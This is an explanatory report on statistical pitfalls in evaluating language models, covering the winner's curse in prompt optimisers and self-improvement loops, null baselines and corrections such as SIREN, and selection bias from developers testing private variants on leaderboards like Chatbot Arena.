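The ten linear models in the hard case also benefited from a programming error, which multiplied some items' features by a factor that depended on how many events involved them. The supposedly simple encoder therefore received information about each item's connections. Moon and colleagues retrained five pairs of models on each benchmark, with identical starting conditions within each pair except for the correction. Correcting the error lowered the average score from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA, so almost all of the linear encoder's apparent ability on these benchmarks had come from the error. No checkpoint rule could reveal this problem, and researchers can find others like it only by checking what each arm receives.

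A treated arm can also beat a fair control for a reason other than the one claimed. Gao and colleagues built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which each letter had a fixed meaning, such as C for "expected" behaviour. With the same lettering, steering shifted the model's preference towards the intended answer by 4.63 more than random directions did, on a log-likelihood scale. They then gave the letters new meanings. In one version, steering still favoured the original letter by 3.00, but its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33.

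The random directions had shown that not just any push of that size would produce the shift. They could not distinguish a direction for "expected" from a direction for the letter C, because both predict the same result until the letters change. A researcher who suspects such an alternative needs a test in which the two explanations predict different results.

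## Prompt optimisers and self-improvement loops

In most of the searches described so far, researchers had all their candidates before they scored any. An automatic optimiser instead writes new candidates based on the scores of earlier ones. It may test more than a hundred versions of a prompt on the same few questions, so luck from one round carries over into the next.

### Propose, score, keep, repeat

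A simple optimiser works like this:

1. Run the current instruction on some training questions and collect the failures.
2. Show the failures to a language model and ask it for one or more rewrites.
3. Score the rewrites on a selection set, which is a fixed group of other questions.
4. If the best rewrite beats the current instruction's score, make it the new current instruction. Go back to step 1.

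*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested two optimisers of this kind. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one that does well on some of the selection questions, and a language model revises it after reading attempts made with that prompt at a few training tasks. GEPA scores the revision on the whole selection set only if it does better than the original on those training tasks. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task, and accepts an edit only if the selection score rises above the best so far.

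Other systems use the same loop to change an agent's tools or code. When a model proposes changes to itself, researchers call the process self-improvement.

### How luck builds up and sets the bar

Suppose the team uses such a loop to find an instruction that makes its model admit uncertainty. Each round produces four rewrites, and the loop scores them all on the same 200 prompts. None of the rewrites has any effect, so the true rate stays at 10%. If the errors are independent, the current instruction's score is simply the highest score so far:

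| Round | Scores so far, including the start | Average score of the current instruction | Chance that this round replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 21 | 14.0% | 19% |
| 20 | 81 | 15.2% | 5% |

The loop accepts about three rewrites in 20 rounds, mostly early on. On a chart, this would look like learning that gradually levels off.

The lucky score also often makes the team reject real improvements. After round 20, a rewrite that truly raised the rate to 13% would beat the current score only about 18% of the time. If the team scored both instructions on 200 new prompts, the better one would win about 83% of the time. But a rewrite with no effect would then win half the time, and every win would look like progress. With new prompts in each round, the accepted gains would add up to about 49 points after 20 rounds, even if the instruction never improved.

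Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call the possible blocking effect "lock-in". In a small exploratory test with three runs per version, they compared a reused selection set with one redrawn every round. Loops with fresh sets accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for the reused set, and a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%, though the difference could be chance). The final instructions improved held-out accuracy by 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with the reused set. An acceptance threshold that is too high can therefore be useful when most rewrites are harmful.

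### Measuring again after each accepted change

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, encountered a severe case of lock-in while improving a harness, the code and instructions that let a language model act as an agent. After one lucky score became the threshold for acceptance, the loop rejected eight candidates in a row. They then had the loop re-measure the harness after every accepted edit and compare the next candidates with the new score.

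In each round, a language model proposed two edits to the harness of a trip-planning agent, and the researchers ran each edited harness four times on 48 development tasks. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, three accepted edits scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 in the runs used to accept them. The same harnesses scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to the winner's curse, but choosing the better of two candidates explains only a small part of them. Single runs had a standard deviation of 0.023, so the average of four has a standard error of 0.0115, and picking the better of two adds about 0.006 by chance. The three drops average 0.030, but they come from three of the ten accepted edits and so may be the clearest cases. Scores of an unchanged system also drifted by up to 0.05 between nights. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the three accepted edits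 averaged 0.378 both when the loop judged them and when it measured them again.

The loop could accept an edit that lowered the score by up to 0.02, as long as certain failures did not become much more common. Under the normal approximation, an edit with no effect would pass the score rule 89% of the time. One accepted edit was an accidental placebo, because it activated a self-check whose instruction file did not exist.

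Measuring again on the same 48 tasks removes luck in the agent's behaviour, but not luck in how well an edit happens to suit those tasks. To check for the second kind of luck, the researchers had set aside 72 other tasks. The smaller model's score on these rose from 0.164 to 0.297, almost the same gain as on the development tasks (0.158 to 0.301). Most of the loop's overall gain was therefore real, even though some of its measurements were too high.

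### Two gains of six points

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on HotpotQA, where a model answers questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, and on the competition problems of MATH-500. Both optimisers started from one-line instructions. For each run with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers simulated how much the best of k candidates would gain by luck:

1. For each selection question, take the difference between the winning prompt's score and the starting prompt's score.
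2. Subtract the average difference, so that no overall gain remains.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference at random and average the results. This gives the gain of one simulated candidate.
4. Repeat step 3 for k candidates and keep the highest gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 20,000 such maxima.

Each run has its own null distribution because the runs differ in number of candidates, number of questions and noise. All gains in the table are in points.

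| Run | Candidates | Selection questions | Gain on selection set | Median gain by chance | 95th percentile by chance | Gain on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |

SkillOpt and GEPA each gained 6.0 points on their MATH-500 selection questions. SkillOpt made 20 tries on 50 questions, and luck alone would produce a gain that large more than half the time. Almost none of SkillOpt's gain remained on the test set. GEPA scored only three revisions on its full selection set, so its gain was above the 95th percentile of what luck alone would produce, and most of it remained on the test set. Only those three revisions count as tries because GEPA screened out others on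 training tasks, and that screening could not favour revisions that happened to do well on the selection questions.

Researchers can't tell what improved just from seeing that a prompt beat the null. The model got 18 test problems right only with GEPA's prompt. With the starting prompt, it had given no readable final answer to 12 of them, and an answer equivalent to the correct one but in the wrong format to the other 6. The new prompt had mainly got the model to finish its answers in the form the scorer accepts.

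SkillOpt lost on HotpotQA because it accepted a harmful edit, not just because a lucky gain disappeared. The edit was an instruction to include qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This matched the expected answer on a few selection questions but made answers too long on many others.

In a rerun with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but its test score fell by 3.2. The researchers saved no null for this run and chose not to use the one from DeepSeek. If the noise was similar, the gain was far above what the best of 20 independent candidates would reach by chance. The starting document had scored only 62.0 on the selection questions, while the plain starting prompt scored 82.2 on the test. Chance probably can't explain that gap, so some of the gain may reflect a difference in how the two scores were produced.

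### Selection sets of 8 to 256 questions

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each loop produced four rewrites per round, usually for 20 rounds. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 held-out questions.

They first checked how much of a winner's lead over the other rewrites in its round was real. Their noise model uses the same formula as before to split the lead into a real part and a part due to luck. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted real share differed from the measured one by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few disastrous rewrites. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51%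 of the winner's lead was real.

The model's predictions were also close on average for rewrites that loops accepted in their first round. With 16 questions, the rewrites' gains were too high by 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions they were too high by 3.2 points (predicted 3.8), and with 256 by 0.1 (predicted 1.3). The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the gains were too high by 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0.

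The model does not cover later rounds, when the current instruction has already been selected using the same questions. The next table shows the current instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, in points, after subtracting the same difference for the starting instruction.

| Selection questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
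| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The inflation grows quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the example with no real effects. Using four times as many questions should halve it, which is consistent with the change from 16 to 64 questions.

These figures come from a study that the researchers registered in advance, with eight runs per setting. It also compared rules for accepting a rewrite. The greedy rule accepts any rewrite with a higher score. McNemar's test looks only at questions on which the two instructions differ, and requires a significant lead. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes gate uses a pilot study to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepts only those with a positive expected effect. The results with 16 questions, in points of held-out accuracy, were:

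| Rule | Average effect of one decision on fresh questions | Whole runs, compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | – |
| McNemar's test | +0.06 | about −5 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | −1.6 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | −2.1 |

The stricter rules helped with single decisions, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites, but none beat the greedy rule over whole runs. McNemar's test accepted only three rewrites in 16 runs on TREC, where the first rewrite often brought a large real gain. The averages for select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals include zero.

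A larger selection set was more reliable. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the greedy loops' held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for another. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference.

Hu and Tang also started loops from an instruction that was already good, and tested GEPA and another optimiser, MIPROv2. Each cell gives the gain on the selection set, followed by the gain on held-out questions.

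| Method and task | 16 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop from a good instruction, TREC | +14.8, −1.5 | +6.0, +4.6 |
| Loop from a good instruction, Banking77 | +11.7, +0.2 | +3.6, +2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | +38.8, +19.2 | +15.9, +18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | +18.8, +1.2 | +2.9, +1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | +11.2, +5.8 | +12.1, +11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | +5.0, −1.6 | +2.5, +0.1 |

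With 16 questions, loops that started from a good instruction gained 12 to 15 points by their own scores, but their real gains were close to zero. GEPA's real gains were about the same for both set sizes because the comparison fixed the total number of evaluations, which allowed about 40 revisions with the small set and about four with the large one. A small selection set therefore makes an optimiser's own score misleading, but does not always lead to a worse prompt. These results do not contradict GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

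### A correction for a finished search

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN, which begins after the optimiser has stopped:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the optimiser kept.
2. Take a pool of questions that the optimiser never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
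4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

To compute the confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question contributes to the result, both directly and through its effect on the weights, then repeatedly reweights the questions at random. This takes little compute because the optimiser does not have to run again.

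The mathematical guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, an independent pool that is large relative to the number of candidates, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Smoothness matters when candidates are nearly tied, because one question can then change the winner. In simulations of near ties, intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for smooth weights.

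The researchers tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions, with two optimisers and four search budgets. On mathematics with random search, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.1 points. Using the highest score to judge whether tuning had helped gave the right answer in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 using SIREN.

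Most of this advantage comes from the choice of reference, the expected score under SIREN's own weighting. The main experiments gave each candidate a weight proportional to e^s, where s is the candidate's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%, so the estimate is close to a plain average over the shortlist. A team that deploys the best candidate would usually want to know that candidate's accuracy. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases.

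Marchenko and Somov also treated their pool of optimised prompts as fixed when they built a null for the best one. In a further test on the toxic comments, they scored the prompts on all the examples instead of on the worst group. The best gain was 0.7 points, against 0.8 expected by chance, and the five significant differences were all losses. Keeping the prompts fixed is appropriate if the optimiser never used the test examples, but if it did, a different sample would have led to different prompts.

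### Why the null must rerun the loop

Suppose an optimiser tries 20 small edits on 200 questions. Each edit changes the outcome on a different four questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. If the optimiser tests every edit separately and keeps the best, it gains 1.7 percentage points by luck on average. If it instead keeps every edit that raises the score and builds the next one on top, it gains 7.5 points on average, even though the number of candidates, the questions and the noise in each edit are the same. A null baseline that takes the best of 20 independent draws is therefore right for separate testing but far too low for the loop.

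Real edits overlap and share errors, which has the opposite effect. Hu and Tang could compare the two kinds of search because MIPROv2 writes its instructions in advance, while GEPA builds on earlier winners. Their single-round selection model overestimated MIPROv2's excess gains with 16 questions (on TREC, 9.0 points predicted and 5.5 measured; on Banking77, 7.7 predicted and 6.6 measured). Where GEPA's excess was large, it was 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction after 1,000 evaluations, and 1.5 to 1.9 times in longer runs with 16 questions.

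Loops vary in how strongly they depend on earlier scores. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) tested this with a language model that adapts neural operators, networks that learn to solve families of equations. Reassigning the past scores among the earlier attempts changed the model's next proposal by more than random variation would explain, but writing the same scores in another notation did not. However, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports no significant loss of accuracy when prompt optimisers learned from incorrect labels, so some optimisers may gain mostly from general rewriting.

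To find out what gain its loop would report if no rewrite helped, the team could build a null that keeps this dependence:

1. Choose some of the selection questions by tossing a coin for each.
2. Run the loop from the start. Whenever it scores a rewrite, reverse the rewrite's gain or loss over the starting instruction on the chosen questions.
3. Let the loop use these altered scores to accept rewrites and to propose the next ones.
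4. Record the final gain, then repeat with new coin tosses.

Using the same chosen questions throughout a run preserves the errors that the rewrites share. The method is only approximate for optimisers such as GEPA, because a language model that reads the answers may notice that the altered scores do not match them.

Loops that train a model's weights need a null too. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated a copy of Qwen3-8B with no further training in the same way as models that had trained on their own answers. They took the problems that the original model had failed in all 128 tries and counted how many each model solved at least once in its own 128 tries. The untrained copy solved 7 of 25, or 28%, while one self-trained model scored 32%. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven cases, but the stricter rule still gave 5.8% on average when the researchers compared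 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, so measuring the null only once had been misleading. This control repeats the evaluation but not the training or the choice of training examples.

Rerunning a whole loop is slow. The optimisation runs of Giummarra and colleagues took between 6 and 40 hours each on their computers, so the 19 null runs needed for a p-value of 5% would take from 5 days to a month. A team that only wants to know whether its final instruction beats the starting one can score both on new questions. In the loops of Hu and Tang with 16 selection questions, the reported gain was typically wrong by 15.5 points. Scoring the two instructions on 64 unused questions reduced the typical error to 5.7 points and removed the upward bias, using about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. The average true gain was 6.2 points, so a team would need a few hundred new questions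 to measure it well.

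## Leaderboards where developers submit their best variant

A public leaderboard often lists only the model that a developer chose to publish, whereas an optimiser's log lists every candidate it tried. One developer may have tested 20 private variants and published the best, while a rival submitted the only model it had. The gap between their scores depends on how good each developer's models usually are, how many variants each one tested, and luck.

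Suppose both developers train equally good models on average. On a leaderboard that rates models by users' votes, the true ratings of each developer's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the votes add noise with a standard error of 6.3 points. The developer with 20 variants will lead the rival by 39.2 points on average. By the earlier formula, 3.6 points of this lead are luck and would vanish in a new vote. The other 35.6 points are a real difference between the two published models, but they come from having 20 models to pick from, and the rival could have gained as much by doing the same.

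### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51%.

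Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many anonymous variants on the site before a release. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 pairings and asked the models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta ran its tests just before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then published one that ranked second.

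Some of these attributions rest on only one or two replies, and the count does not show how many variants competed for the same published slot. But LMArena, which runs the site, did not dispute the count when it listed the paper's errors in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points. An earlier version gave a gain of 100. In a technical note on that version, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose arbitrary width determined the result. LMArena instead simulated 50 identical submissions using real Arena data, found negligible differences between their ratings, and called the effect "an order of magnitude less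 than claimed". In its public reply, LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

### Identical variants and different ones

LMArena simulated submissions that all had the same true rating, so the highest score could only be due to luck, whereas Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true ratings differed. The table shows how much this difference matters, in rating points, for the best of 20 variants with 3,000 votes each, if ratings and noise are normally distributed.

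| Standard deviation of true ratings | Average gain from choosing the best | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| 26 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.8 |

A standard deviation of 26 points reproduces the simulated gain of 50.

An appendix by Singh and colleagues largely agrees with LMArena about identical variants. It estimates a gain of 17.7 points for 50 of them, but the √(2 ln k) approximation it uses overestimates the gain. The exact expected maximum gives 14.3, close to LMArena's 11. For 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix estimates a gain of about 56 points (47 by the exact calculation) and calls it a selection bias that no number of votes removes. The gain does persist, but about nine tenths of it is real quality, so "bias" is a misleading word for it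 if the question is how good the published model is.

The size of the gain depends on how much real variants differ, and there is little evidence on that. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. But the paper describes these figures as "the extreme ends of the scores", so the gap may have been selected for its size. Two identical copies of the smaller Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena rightly objects that their intervals overlap, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But the leaderboard is so crowded that four other models scored between the two copies.

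LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer for a user choosing a model, but it does not settle which developer trains better models, because that claim is about the training recipe rather than one checkpoint. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models with several private tries overtook a stronger family with a single submission.

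A variant may also be better only at winning Arena votes. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Private tests also give developers prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues took 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data from the Arena, its win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judged those wins on 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment does not measure a gain in Arena rating.

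### What fresh votes and new rules change

LMArena's strongest point is that votes keep arriving after a release, so the luck in a chosen variant's rating fades. How fast it fades depends on whether the site keeps counting the old votes. Suppose a developer picks the highest-rated of 27 identical variants after 2,000 votes each. On average, the winner's rating is about 15.5 points too high. If the site pools old and new votes, 2,000 new votes halve the error, and it takes 14,000 new votes to bring it below 2 points. Rating the winner only on votes cast after the choice would remove the error immediately, as a fresh test set does. Neither method removes the advantage of having more variants to choose from.

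Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* states that all developers may test multiple variants before release, subject to the system's constraints, and receive the results privately. A large laboratory can still make more tries under this policy, because it has more variants to test.

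Later rules address the risk that the tested model differs from the released one. Under Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the released version. The score stays preliminary until the official release, and Arena removes the model if it is not public within two weeks. With these rules, Arena would catch a case like the customised Llama 4 entry, but readers would still not know how many variants the published model had beaten.

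### Luck among the models on the board

Even if every developer submits only one model, the leader of a crowded board is probably a little lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues estimate how much by resampling the benchmark's tasks:

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
2. Rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
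4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

The result estimates how far the top score exceeds the winner's true performance. Each draw has fewer tasks than the benchmark because full-size resamples would too often preserve small leads that may be due to chance. Using fewer tasks adds enough noise for closely matched models to change places. The same calculation gives a correction for every other rank.

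Xu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their score to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

The resamples also give rank probabilities, the shares of draws in which a model takes each place. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. For both leaders, the range of ranks covering 80% of draws runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier if their ranges share a rank, which gives a top tier of 13 models. A rank probability describes how stable a position is under new draws of tasks, so 30.5% is not the probability that a model is truly the best.

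Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. Only two benchmarks had a single model in the top tier. When Xu and colleagues checked the correction on split halves of each benchmark, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The method can re-rank only the models whose results are on the board. If the leader was the best of 20 private variants, the other 19 are missing from every draw, and the correction will usually be too small.

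### A null hypothesis about the developer

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, address the missing variants. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants, published or hidden, is truly better than a rival model. Rejecting it shows that at least one variant is better, though not necessarily the published one. The same cutoff also gives at most a 5% overall chance of approving a published model that is no better than the rival.

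The test uses z, the published lead divided by its standard error. High values of z are most likely under the null hypothesis when all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen calculate the cutoff for that case. Each variant's lead subtracts the same rival score, so if the rival was unlucky, all the leads are too large. The correlation between two leads is

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)),

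where ρ_w is the correlation between the errors of two variants' scores and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's errors and the rival's. Even if all the scores are independent, r is 1/2. The probability that the best of k variants reaches a lead of z is then

1 − E[Φ((z − √r H) / √(1 − r))^k],

where H is a draw from the standard bell curve that represents the luck common to all the leads, and E is the average over H. The cutoff is the z at which this probability falls to 5%. With ρ_b = 0.5, the cutoffs are:

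| Variants tried | If ρ_w is at least 0.9 | If ρ_w is at least 0.7 | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| 27 | 2.22 | 2.55 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 2.81 | 3.29 |

Every column except the Bonferroni correction requires a lower bound on ρ_w that holds for every pair of variants. An average ρ_w is not enough, because a family of near-copies may include one very different variant, which gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

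Outsiders cannot measure ρ_w for hidden variants, and measurements on public models depend heavily on the method. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. The variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.89 across individual questions, but only 0.46 for the errors in the combined score. GSM8K supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the score's sampling variance, because both tests counted equally and the smaller one was noisier. When they also treated MMLU's choice of subjects as random, the correlation for the combined score's errors rose to 0.92.

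Each variant on the Arena gets its own votes, so a common set of questions does not raise or lower all the variants' ratings together. Yang and Chen estimated ratings from 135,632 public Arena votes and found correlations close to zero between models from the same developer. Each private variant therefore gives the developer nearly a full extra chance at a high rating.

### How many tries a lead can survive

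Developers rarely disclose k, so Yang and Chen calculate how many tries would make a lead unconvincing, which a reader can also do with the formula for random guessers. The simplest version of their calculation divides 5% by the lead's one-sided p-value. If the p-value is 0.0045, the lead remains significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for up to 11 tries.

They applied their test to 394 leads between neighbouring models from different organisations on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored models on fixed benchmarks. Only three leads passed the ordinary 5% test with k = 1, and the median z was 0.17. The table lists those three leads and two from the leaderboard's second version.

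| Lead | z | Tries it survives under Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first place | 2.61 | 11 |
| Version 1, second place | 3.26 | 88 |
| Version 1, third place | 1.81 | 1 |
| Version 2, first place | 2.44 | 6 |
| Version 2, fourth place | 3.01 | 38 |

Three of the 394 leads pass the test if the developer tried only one variant, two still pass if it tried up to 11, and one passes even with 27, the number that Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta on the Arena. Hidden selection matters little for the other 391, because sampling error could already explain them. A lead that fails the test may still be real, but the published scores are too weak to prove it.

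A lead can survive more tries if the hidden variants are assumed to be correlated. If every pair of hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the first-place lead on version 1 would survive 17 tries instead of 11. But when Yang and Chen also allowed for uncertainty in the lead's standard error and in ρ_b, the number fell to 8. With that allowance, the lead would survive 27 tries only if the correlation were at least 0.85, but in the public families they measured on this leaderboard, the lowest correlation within a family was at most 0.79.

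A reader can do the Bonferroni calculation for any leaderboard that publishes standard errors. For two Arena models with 3,000 votes each, the standard error of the lead is about 9 points, which gives:

| Lead in rating points | z | One-sided p-value | Tries it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.67 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.23 | 0.013 | 3 |
| 25 | 2.79 | 0.0026 | 18 |
| 30 | 3.35 | 0.0004 | about 120 |

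A rough idea of k is often enough, because the number of variants needed to produce a lead by selection alone rises steeply with the size of the lead. A 20-point lead is unconvincing if the developer tried even four variants, while a 30-point lead would remain convincing after far more tries than anyone has documented. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, organisations submitted six models each on average, and 3.2% submitted at least 27, though these counts exclude variants tested only in private.

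The calculation assumes that the developer fixed its variants before seeing any scores. If the developer instead keeps revising a model in response to private Arena results, much as a prompt optimiser revises prompts, the calculation can overstate how many tries it would take for selection alone to explain a lead.

It also tests only whether some variant beats the rival. If each developer's variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between one random model from each has a standard deviation of about 30 points. A 30-point lead is therefore hardly any evidence that a developer usually trains better models, even if it tried only one variant, though it is good evidence that the developer has a better model. To compare the developers' usual models, readers need the scores of all the variants on both sides, which Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish.
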